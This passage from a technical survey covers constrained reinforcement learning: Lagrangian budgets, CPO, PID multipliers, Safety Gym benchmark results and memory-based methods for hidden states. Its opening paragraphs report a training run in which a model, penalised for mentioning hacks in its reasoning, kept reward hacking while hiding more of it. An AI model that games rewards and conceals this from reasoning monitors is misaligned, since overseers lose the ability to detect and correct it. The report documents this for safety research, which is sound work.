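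Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. Anyone who judged the run by that reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

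This was one small run and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

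## Keeping expected violations within a budget

A designer often knows what share of runs may end in a violation but not what penalty would produce that share. The learner therefore usually adjusts the penalty during training, using the violation signal. The penalty is then a Lagrange multiplier, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of violation.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Let $V_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $V_C(\pi)$ its expected total of violations, and $d$ the budget. The Lagrangian combines them in one expression:

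$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The budget is enforced by finding the smallest value of $L$ over the multiplier $\lambda$ for each policy, then choosing the policy for which this value is highest. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $V_R$. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. The chosen policy is therefore the best one within the budget.

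Learning algorithms approximate this contest by alternating two updates.

1. They change the policy to increase $V_R - \lambda V_C$. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$.
2. They measure the average violation per run, $\hat C$, and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The multiplier rises when measured violations exceed the budget and falls otherwise. It cannot go below zero, because a negative charge would reward violations.

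The second update uses only a running total. If the delivery robot makes 200 runs and the technicians report 20 spoiled measurements, then $\hat C = 0.1$. This calculation doesn't use the robot's sensor readings or the state of the laboratory, so the method still works when the state is hidden. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, makes the same point about methods that constrain a cost, which affects the policy through training, as the reward does.

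The policy update needs more information, because it has to link violations to particular runs and actions. The resulting policy is also limited by its inputs. The multiplier can bring the robot's average violation rate to 5% with or without a microphone, but only a robot with a microphone can restrict its shortcuts to the silent runs.

Poor inputs can also make learning harder. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues replaced the robots' usual lidar and body readings with small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy, including plain PPO, which ignores violations. On the other three, all methods earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with the usual readings, and even less with a camera outside it. The outside camera presumably shows most of the hazards, so missing information probably doesn't fully explain the lower rewards.

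### The price of a violation in the shortcut example

The shortcut always earns the delivery robot 4 points more than the detour. The two routes are equally good when the expected penalty for violations is also 4 points, so the robot switches routes when the penalty per violation equals 4 divided by the probability of a violation.

| What the robot perceives | Run in which the 5% budget runs out | Probability of a violation on the shortcut | Price of indifference | Reward gained by raising the budget to 6% |
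|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hazard | Any run | 0.1 | 40 | 0.40 |
| The hum | A run with a hum | 0.308 | 13 | 0.13 |
| The hazard itself | A hazardous run | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |

As with a fixed penalty, the robot without a microphone can mix the two routes without loss only when the multiplier is exactly 40. A fixed penalty doesn't determine how often the robot takes each route, but an adjustable multiplier does. The multiplier rises while the robot always takes the shortcut, falls while it never does, and stops changing only when the violation rate is exactly 5%, which happens when the robot takes the shortcut in half of its runs.

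The same reasoning gives the other two policies. At a penalty of 13, the robot with a microphone always takes the shortcut in silence and randomises only during a hum. In silence, the shortcut is worth taking at any penalty up to 148. At a penalty of 4, the robot with full sight always takes the shortcut in safe runs and randomises in hazardous ones.

The multiplier also measures how much reward a looser budget would add. With a multiplier of 40, raising the budget by one percentage point allows 0.01 more violations per run and adds 0.40 points. Better sensors lower the multiplier at a 5% budget, but at a 1% budget the hum raises it from 40 to 148, because the robot would use any extra allowance on silent runs, where it gains the most points per violation. A multiplier tuned for one budget or sensor is therefore a poor guess for another.

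A good policy uses its violation budget first where violations gain the most reward, so each further unit of budget adds less reward. Tomilin and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained PPOLag, the Lagrangian version of PPO, with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

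Suppose the robot without a microphone switches to the best policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$ after every update, with $\lambda$ starting at 0.5 and $\eta = 20$. Each round of shortcuts exceeds the budget by 0.05, which raises the multiplier by 1. The robot therefore takes the shortcut in every run for 40 rounds, at twice the permitted violation rate. The multiplier is then 40.5, so the robot switches to the detour. This lowers the multiplier to 39.5, and the robot switches back.

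From then on, the robot alternates between always taking the risky option and never taking it. Its violation rate averages 5% over many rounds, but the final policy has a rate of either 10% or zero. One remedy is to save policies from many rounds and pick one at random before each run, which brings the expected violation rate back to 5%.

Most learners change their policy gradually, which turns the switching into slower cycles. If $p$ is the probability of taking the shortcut, the Lagrangian is

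$$L = 6 + 4p - \lambda\,(0.1p - 0.05).$$

The Lagrangian's slope in $p$ is $4 - 0.1\lambda$, so $p$ starts to fall when the multiplier $\lambda$ passes 40. But $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as $p$ is above 0.5. By the time $p$ reaches 0.5, $\lambda$ is well above 40, so $p$ continues to fall. The robot is then too cautious until $\lambda$ drops below 40, when $p$ starts to rise and the cycle repeats.

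### Constrained policy optimisation, Lagrangian PPO and PID control

Achiam and colleagues tried to avoid this lag in 2017 with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which checks the budget within each policy update. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. CPO estimates how a small policy change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget and stays inside a trust region, a limit on how far the action probabilities can change in one update. If the current policy is over budget, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

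The predictions are approximate, so a single update can still exceed the budget. The theoretical limit on the new policy's expected cost is

$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the size of the trust region, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy resumes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varphi = 0.01$, the values Gao and colleagues used, the excess can be up to $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, this bound is 140, but a robot that violates the constraint at every step has a discounted total of only 100, so the guarantee is informative only for very small changes.

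CPO also needs costly calculations with second derivatives. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei combined PPO with the simpler multiplier update to make PPOLag, which remains a standard baseline. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel followed in 2020 with a multiplier based on a PID controller, a common device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

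$\Delta$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set their weights. With only the $I$ term, the formula gives the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, damps the cycles because it shrinks as soon as violations start to fall, while the accumulated excess is still high. The derivative term, $K_D\partial$, raises the multiplier when violations are increasing, even if they are still within the budget.

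### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Most comparisons of these methods use Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, or its successor Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot called Point or a wheeled one called Car moves around an arena. In Goal, the robot drives to a target, which moves each time the robot reaches it, and should avoid hazard zones. The first level has eight zones in random positions. In Button, the robot must press the correct button while avoiding hazard zones and moving objects. In Circle, it earns reward for driving quickly around a centre point and incurs a cost for leaving the permitted area. In the velocity tasks, robots with different bodies run forwards under a speed limit.

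The environment returns a cost at every step, separate from the reward. Researchers usually report the average reward and the average total cost per episode, with a cost limit of 25 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025) instead sets the limit to zero for the earlier methods and also measures the probability that an episode is safe. With a zero limit, the ordinary multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost cannot be below the limit.

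The robots in the navigation tasks detect hazards by lidar, so the scores mainly measure how well a method uses the violation signal. They are much less informative about agents that cannot sense the hazard.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table shows the reward and cost of four of the methods near the end of training.

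| Task (cost limit 25) | PPOLag | CPO | PPO with PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Point Button | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Car Goal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Car Button | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
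| Humanoid (speed limit) | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,497 / 18.0 |

CSPO, the new method, adds an extra term to the multiplier while the policy is over budget. To avoid overshooting, the term is smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on the cost. The term is zero within the budget, so it does not change which policy is best. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPOLag exceeded it on four, three of them by less than 2. CSPO did not always get the highest reward. On HalfCheetah, it scored 2,008, while FOCOPS, which also stayed within the limit, scored 2,871.

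Small differences in such tables deserve caution. On the easiest CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that with five seeds the 95% confidence interval extended an average of about 22% either side of the mean. Tuning can also reverse a ranking. In Point Push, FOCOPS had earned more than twice as much reward as PPOLag, but a tighter limit on how far each update can move the policy raised PPOLag's reward to about 81 and put it ahead. That limit is a general PPO setting, unrelated to the constraint.

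### Violations before training ends

A method can finish training with a cost below 25 after many earlier violations. On the CRAX task Humanoid Velocity, every constrained method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked ended within the limit, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the whole budget. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Lagrangian methods remained above the limit for long periods and CPO stayed near or above it.

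A higher starting multiplier would reduce the early violations, but Belouadah and colleagues found that it often made PPOLag's policy overly cautious, while a low one could lead to long periods of violation or to oscillation. They also measured how long each method took to get back under the limit, in epochs of 20,000 steps. On Point Goal, PPOLag took 7.1 epochs on average and CSPO took 3.1, and PPOLag spent 112 epochs over the limit while CSPO spent 66. On Ant, CSPO recovered in 5.2 epochs instead of 14.0, but both methods spent about 122 epochs over the limit. On Point Button, CSPO recovered faster but spent 104 epochs over the limit against PPOLag's 83, so fast recovery evidently does not guarantee fewer violations.

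The evidence on PID control is mixed too. In CRAX, it had a smaller total excess during training than PPOLag on every task where either exceeded the limit, but its final policies met the limit in only 19 of 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 23 for PPOLag. On Point Goal in Safety-Gymnasium, it exceeded the limit in 144 epochs, more than PPOLag did. A controller can exceed a limit often but only slightly, so more epochs over the limit do not necessarily mean a larger total excess.

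Violations during training harm nobody if the robot learns in a simulator, but in a real building they spoil measurements. The budget doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the final policy.

### When the learner underestimates the cost

Gao and colleagues trace many of the violations during training to the cost critic, a learned function that estimates future violations and guides the policy update. Even if the critic's estimates are right on average, choosing the action that looks safest favours actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose two routes each carry a 10% risk, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The lower of the two estimates is 5% in three cases out of four and 15% in the fourth, so a learner that picks the route with the lower estimate faces an average estimated risk of 7.5%, while the true risk is still 10%.

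Gao and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing the critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training for both CPO and the PID method. The multiplier in PPOLag relies on measured violations, so it should keep rising despite the critic's error. The error is therefore likely to prolong violations rather than leave the final policy permanently over budget.

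Their remedy, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and charges the agent extra for approaching similar ones. The extra cost in state $s$ depends on the ten most similar stored states $s_i$:

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\lVert f(s) - f(s_i)\rVert^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

The function $f$ compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers. A stored state identical to the current one adds 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. MICE normalises the result and multiplies it by a weight, which increases when the critic underestimates the true cost and decreases when the critic overestimates it. The weight also shrinks over time, so the extra cost eventually disappears.

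Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four running tasks with six seeds each. On the running tasks, MICE kept the average cost below 25 throughout training. On the navigation tasks, it reduced violations and earned similar or higher rewards than the other methods. The benefit depended on where the extra cost applied. When they replaced that cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere, the reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A simpler correction, using the higher of two critics' estimates, removed only part of the bias.

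MICE can compare only what the agent observes. To the delivery robot without a microphone, every shortcut looks the same as the ones that spoiled a measurement, so MICE adds the same extra cost to safe and hazardous runs.

### A limit on collisions leaves no margin

A collision signal is 0 whether a robot passes 1 millimetre or 1 metre from an obstacle. If shorter paths earn more reward, a policy that only has to limit collisions will pass as close as it can. Hao studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target behind two pillars. The policy received the position and speed of the arm's tip and the position of the target, but nothing about the pillars. During training, the pillars had a radius of 30 millimetres and drifted by up to 15 millimetres around fixed positions. In the tests, Hao increased the radius to as much as 55 millimetres.

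The arm has limited sensors, but it can still learn to avoid the pillars because they are always in nearly the same place. If their layout changed between episodes, it would have no basis for avoiding them.

One version of the reward included a small penalty for each step inside a pillar. Another added an artificial potential field, a penalty that starts 80 millimetres from the pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer. Hao trained with 30 seeds for each version and 10 for each of two larger collision penalties. The last three columns show how often the arm reached its target without a collision.

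| Reward | Clearance at 30 mm radius | Radius 30 mm | Radius 40 mm | Radius 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 and potential field | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The arm follows the same path as before because the potential field does not help it detect a wider pillar. The path is far enough away that a pillar 25 millimetres wider usually does not reach it, but the extra distance makes the path about 19% longer.

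The arm did not keep a margin with better sensing either. When Hao gave the policy the pillars' positions and clearances but kept only the small collision penalty, the arm still collided in 58% of episodes at a radius of 40 millimetres. Hao suggests that the penalty may have been too low to make a detour worthwhile.

Hao tested fixed penalties rather than a Lagrangian method or CPO, but the results suggest how a budget could fail. With a penalty of 10, the arm collided in 1.0% of episodes at the training radius. Those policies would have met a 2% collision budget, although they succeeded in only 18% of episodes with the widest pillars. A stricter collision budget might produce more clearance, but the signal doesn't require it.

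The natural fix is to include the margin in the cost, for example by limiting the time the arm spends within 80 millimetres of a pillar. Hao leaves combining a Lagrangian method with a clearance-dependent cost to future work. This would require a distance signal during training, not just a binary collision signal. The simulation was also lenient, since the arm's tip could pass through a pillar and continue, and collisions elsewhere on the arm did not count.

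### Budgets that must hold after every observation

Even when the average cost is accurate, a policy can behave recklessly in some histories. In a worked example from Ho and colleagues, a rover enters tunnel A after its sensor reports rocks, at an expected cost of 8 against a budget of 5. Heading for tunnel A and entering it whatever the sensor reports is worth 12 points, while heading for tunnel B at the start is worth 10.

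Replanning does not solve the problem. A rover that recalculates its plan after a report of rocks still has its whole budget of 5, but entering tunnel A would now exceed it, so the rover turns to tunnel B. It had headed for tunnel A only because the original plan was to enter it whether or not rocks were reported. In the experiments, the replanning rover earned 6.12 points, compared with the 10 available from choosing tunnel B at the start.

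The recursively constrained POMDP prevents both problems by giving every history its own allowance. The allowance starts at $d$ and changes after each action $a_t$:

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Here $C(b_t, a_t)$ is the expected cost of the action under the current belief. Dividing by $\gamma$ converts the remaining allowance to its value at the next step. After every history, the policy's expected future cost must not exceed the allowance. The report of rocks leaves the rover's allowance at 5, so the rule forbids a tunnel with an expected cost of 8.

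Ho and colleagues compared ARCS, their planner for this rule, with CGCP, a planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs. The percentages measure how often the allowance fell below zero during a run.

| Problem | Ordinary budget (CGCP): reward | Allowance exceeded | Recursive budget (ARCS): reward | Allowance exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked tunnel example | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 | 0% |
| Larger tunnel problem | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0% |
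| Collecting rock samples, smaller map | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0% |
| Collecting rock samples, larger map | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 | 0% |

The stricter rule reduced reward by 39% on the larger map but hardly at all on the smaller one. Part of the loss on the larger map may come from the planner, ARCS, rather than the rule. ARCS had five minutes per problem and searches less efficiently than planners for ordinary POMDPs. Even with a budget too loose to rule anything out, ARCS scored only 15.3 on the smaller map after 1,000 seconds, while one of those planners scored 24.0.

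A recursive budget still allows some violations, and the delivery robot with a microphone has a violation rate of 2% under it. The recursive budget also requires more information than the Lagrangian method, which uses only the total number of violations to set its multiplier. The recursive budget's allowance depends on the expected cost of each action given the history, which ARCS calculates from known transition and observation probabilities. A learning agent would first have to estimate those probabilities.

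## Remembering and estimating the hidden state

An agent can learn more about a hidden hazard without a new sensor by remembering its past observations. For example, if the delivery robot listens for the hum twice before it chooses a route, and the errors in the two readings are independent, it can learn more from both readings than from one.

| Readings | Share of runs | Risk of a violation on the shortcut |
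|---|---|---|
| Silent both times | 58% | 0.7% |
| One hum | 32% | 10% |
| Two hums | 10% | 64% |

If the robot remembers only the latest reading, it earns at most 9.35 under the 5% budget, as before. If it remembers both readings, it can take the shortcut in every run with at most one hum and in 22% of the runs with two, which raises its reward to 9.69.

### When the latest observations are not enough

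Two readings are easy to store, but the useful observation may have come much earlier. Suppose a lamp at the building's entrance shows whether a measurement is under way, the measurement lasts for the whole run, and the robot chooses its route 20 steps later. A robot that remembers the lamp can earn 9.8 under the 5% budget, while one that remembers only the last ten steps earns 8, the same as a robot that never saw the lamp.

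A policy that covers every such case must take the whole history as input. With five possible observations and four actions, there are about 51 trillion histories after ten steps. Even writing down an optimal policy can take exponential space (*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, 2022).

The belief is shorter than the history and loses nothing, but there are infinitely many beliefs. Rounding the probabilities does not help much. If the hidden state is one of 49 positions and each probability is a multiple of one tenth, there are still about 52 billion possible beliefs.

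### How hard planning and learning are

Planning means computing a policy when the transition and observation probabilities are known. For an ordinary MDP, this takes polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), finding the best policy is undecidable when the number of steps has no limit, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

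Planning is still hard when the policy has no memory. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) cites earlier proofs that finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is NP-hard, and that approximate planning is hard too. These hardness results also apply to constrained POMDPs, since an ordinary POMDP is a constrained one with a budget too large to restrict the policy.

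A learner that does not know the probabilities also needs data. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proves that for any algorithm there is a POMDP with $H$ steps, $K$ actions and only $2H$ states on which the algorithm needs on the order of $K^H/\epsilon^2$ runs. With fewer, its chance of finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is at most two thirds. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar bound of order $K^{H-1}$ even when the number of states is a small constant. With four actions and 20 steps, $K^{H-1}$ is about 270 billion samples.

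The hard cases resemble a combination lock. The agent has to enter the right sequence of actions, and its observations don't show whether the sequence is right so far. A lock with ten positions and four symbols has about a million codes. If a violation signal marked each wrong symbol as the agent entered it, the agent would need at most 30 failed attempts. With a signal only at the end, it might have to try all the codes.

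Informative observations rule out these worst cases. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of samples if different beliefs about the state always produce noticeably different frequencies of observations. The delivery robot meets this condition with a microphone but not without one. The condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The guarantee limits only the amount of data, so the computation may still take too long.

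### Treating a window of recent steps as the state

Zaccaria and colleagues replace the history with a window of the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations. Each possible window becomes a state of an ordinary constrained MDP. The reward and cost of an action in a window are averages over the hidden states, weighted by the belief the agent would hold if the run had begun with that window. The Lagrangian method can then enforce the budget as it does when the agent sees the state.

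The window model is accurate if whatever happened before the window hardly matters. Zaccaria and colleagues express this as filter stability. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that lead to different beliefs, and extend both with the same action $a$ and observation $o$. For some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the new beliefs must satisfy

$$\lVert b_{h,a,o} - b_{h',a,o} \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\, \lVert b_h - b_{h'} \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

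The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that share no possible state. After $l$ steps, the TV between two beliefs is at most $(1-\kappa)^l$, however different they were before.

Whether this holds depends largely on how fast the hidden state changes. If a measurement lasts for the whole run, what the lamp showed stays relevant, and no positive $\kappa$ works. Suppose instead that a measurement starts with probability 0.05 at each step when none is under way and ends with probability 0.45 when one is. The laboratory is still in use 10% of the time, but without a microphone the influence of old information halves at every step, so $\kappa$ is 0.5. Three steps after the lamp was seen, the risk is 21% if it showed a measurement and 9% if it showed none.

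Adding the microphone breaks the condition, even though it gives the robot more information. Suppose one robot has just seen an empty laboratory and puts the risk at 0, while another knows only the usual 10%. One step later, both hear a hum, and their estimates rise to 17% and 31%. The gap has grown from 10 to 13 percentage points. The inequality has to hold for every possible observation, and a rare but informative one can violate it. Zaccaria and colleagues mention that their results extend to a weaker condition, where the gap only has to shrink over several steps.

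### What the guarantee covers

Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at every step. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that for any policy that acts on windows, the expected discounted totals of reward and cost in the window model differ from the true ones by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At each step, the wrong belief shifts the expected reward by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$. It also shifts the probabilities of the next observation by at most the same amount in total, and the total future reward can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Together these errors are at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Their discounted sum over all future steps gives the other factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

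The error matters more for safety than for reward, because a policy that meets the budget $d$ in the window model may exceed it in reality. Training with the tighter limit $d - \delta(l)$ prevents this, since every policy that meets that limit in the window model also meets the real budget. The tighter limit must also be achievable, so the window must be long enough to make $\delta(l)$ small compared with the slack in the budget.

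The algorithm produces $K$ policies during training. The main theorem bounds how far, on average over these policies, the reward falls short of that of the best policy with full history and the cost exceeds the budget. Both bounds contain the window error, the error in estimating values from samples, and a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Collecting more data does not reduce the window error.

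The theorem's guarantee does not apply to any single one of these policies, including the last. If half of them exceed the budget by 0.3 and the other half stay 0.3 below it, the average excess is zero. As with the oscillating multiplier, a designer would have to draw one of the saved policies at random for each run, so unsafe policies would still run in the real building. The estimate of how much data the algorithm needs also depends on the assumption that it keeps exploring enough, which its updates do not ensure.

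### How long the window has to be

The table gives the error bound for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, and the number of full-length windows for five observations and four actions.

| Window length $l$ | Error bound $\delta(l)$ | Number of windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 128 billion |
| 11 | 0.098 | $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ |

The highest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so the bound of 12.5 at $l = 4$ is useless because no two totals can differ by that much. An error of at most 0.1 needs $l = 11$. The algorithm stores a separate entry for every action in every window, and at eight bytes per entry the table would take up about 33 petabytes. $l = 4$ would be enough only if old information lost 85% of its influence at every step.

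So the guarantee is impractical even in a small problem, unless the hidden state changes very quickly. Short windows may still work well, because the proof assumes that the worst error occurs at every step and always in the same direction, and real errors may be far smaller. An experiment is needed to find out how well short windows work.

### The gridworld experiment

Zaccaria and colleagues tested windows of $l = 0$ to 4 on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach a goal on the opposite side. It earns 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. With probability 0.3, a random action replaces the one it chose. The agent does not see its position. It receives one of five observations (safe, edge, near hazard, unsafe or goal), which is random with probability 0.1.

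Zaccaria and colleagues limited the discounted cost to 0.692 and did not tighten this limit in the main experiment, because $\kappa$ was unknown. The table shows averages over the 10,000 policies from training, which they tested in the real grid rather than in the window model. The last two rows show reference policies computed with known probabilities.

| What the policy uses | Reward | Cost | Cost above the limit |
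|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation ($l = 0$) | 1.60 | 1.37 | 99% |
| $l = 1$ | 1.89 | 1.23 | 78% |
| $l = 2$ | 2.75 | 1.02 | 48% |
| $l = 3$ | 3.18 | 0.99 | 43% |
| $l = 4$ | 3.33 | 0.93 | 34% |
| Belief from the full history | 3.43 | 0.68 | none |
| True position | 4.16 | 0.69 | none |

With a memory window of length $l = 4$, the agent received twice the reward and had a third less cost than with the current observation alone. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, the bound for that window length would be too loose to rule out any result.

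But no window length kept the cost within the limit. Because the agent exceeded the limit at $l = 4$, its reward looks closer to that of the full-history policy than it would at equal cost. Another full-history policy, computed without a limit, earned a reward of 3.90 at a cost of 1.30. Mixing the two full-history policies to match the agent's cost of 0.93 would give a reward of about 3.61, so the shortfall at $l = 4$ is about 0.28 rather than 0.10.

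The excess has several possible causes besides the short window. The averages include policies from before the multiplier had risen. When Zaccaria and colleagues used the step sizes from their theorem, the excess shrank further but the reward grew much more slowly. Tightening the limit at $l = 3$ also reduced the cost and the reward. These experiments used policy values computed exactly in the window model. When the agent had to estimate the values from samples, the results were generally worse.

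### Planning without forgetting

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) observes that guarantees for finite windows seem impossible without forgetting, because the important information could lie arbitrarily far back. Dobson and colleagues show that guarantees for other summaries of the history don't require forgetting. Their condition is that the problem is $\rho$-decodable, meaning that some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is.

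Suppose the planner makes such a guess at every step. If it could identify a correct guess, it could discard everything before that step. It can't, but over enough steps at least one guess is very likely to be correct. The planner therefore tracks how likely each recent step is to be the last one with a correct guess, along with the observations and actions since that step. This summary approximates the current belief well, even though that belief may depend on the entire history.

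For a fixed $\rho$, the computing time is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. An engineer can also quickly compute the best $\rho$ for a given sensor. With the microphone, the delivery robot guesses the laboratory's state correctly 80% of the time in either state, so three readings give a 99% chance of at least one correct guess.

The gridworld is still difficult. Five observations cannot identify its 49 cells, and because $\rho$ is at most 0.094 there, the planner would need 47 steps for the same 99%. The result also assumes known probabilities and covers only reward, with no violation budget.

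A high $\rho$ also does not mean that a hazard is visible. The delivery robot without a microphone can guess between two states by tossing a coin, which gives $\rho = 0.5$. Planning for this robot is easy because it has so little information to use, and even the best plan has to take the shortcut without knowing which state the robot is in.

### Recurrent networks and learned latent states

Most agents that learn from camera images use neither windows in a table nor exact beliefs. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it at every step:

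$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The memory $z_t$ has a fixed size however long the run is, and training determines what the function $f$ keeps. In principle the network can remember the lamp at the entrance for 20 steps or 2,000, but nothing guarantees that it will, and a designer has no counterpart to $\delta(l)$ for judging how much the memory has lost.

A latent-variable model updates this memory at each time step by predicting the next latent state from the last one and the action, then correcting the prediction using the new observation. These are the same two steps as in the exact belief update, but the model learns both from data instead of being given the probabilities $T$ and $O$.

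Hogewind and colleagues built Safe SLAC on such a model. It compresses each camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, into a latent state of 232 numbers. The training loss at each step has four parts:

$$\underbrace{-\log p(o_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1})}_{\text{image}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log p(r_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1})}_{\text{reward}} \; \underbrace{-\,\log p(c_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1})}_{\text{violation}} \; + \; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, p\big)}_{\text{surprise}}$$

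The first three parts are large when the latent state gives low probability to the image, reward or violation signal that occurred. The last part measures how much the corrected latent state $q$, which uses the new image, differs from the predicted one $p$, so minimizing it trains the model to anticipate what comes next.

The violation term makes the model suitable for safety by training it to keep details that predict violations. A latent state of 232 numbers cannot hold every detail of an image, and training favours the details that reduce the loss. A small warning lamp covers few pixels and may have no effect on reward, so a model that predicts only images and rewards can drop it with little increase in loss. If the lamp predicts violations, dropping it also increases the violation term. The policy and its critics work from the latent state, so they cannot use a detail that the model has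 discarded.

It is less clear how much the violation term helps in practice, because Hogewind and colleagues did not train a version without it. Label prediction hardly helped the world model in the ball maze, perhaps because the label had too little weight. The same could happen here, since the image term sums errors over 12,288 values and the violation term concerns a single bit.

The length of the training sequences also limits what the model learns to remember. Safe SLAC trains on sequences of ten steps, each covering two simulator steps. If a clue appears 30 simulator steps before the violation it predicts, the two never occur in the same training sequence, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to remember the clue. The trained model updates its memory throughout the episode, but it learned what to keep from these short sequences.

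### How well Safe SLAC works

Safe SLAC feeds the latent state to a policy, a reward critic and a critic that estimates future violations. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the violation budget. Hogewind and colleagues found that the violation critic's estimates were too biased to set the multiplier, and the agent failed to learn safe policies. They blame this partly on the agent's limited view. The final version instead sets the multiplier from the violations that occur in each training episode.

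They tested it on six Safety Gym tasks with camera images, a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds.

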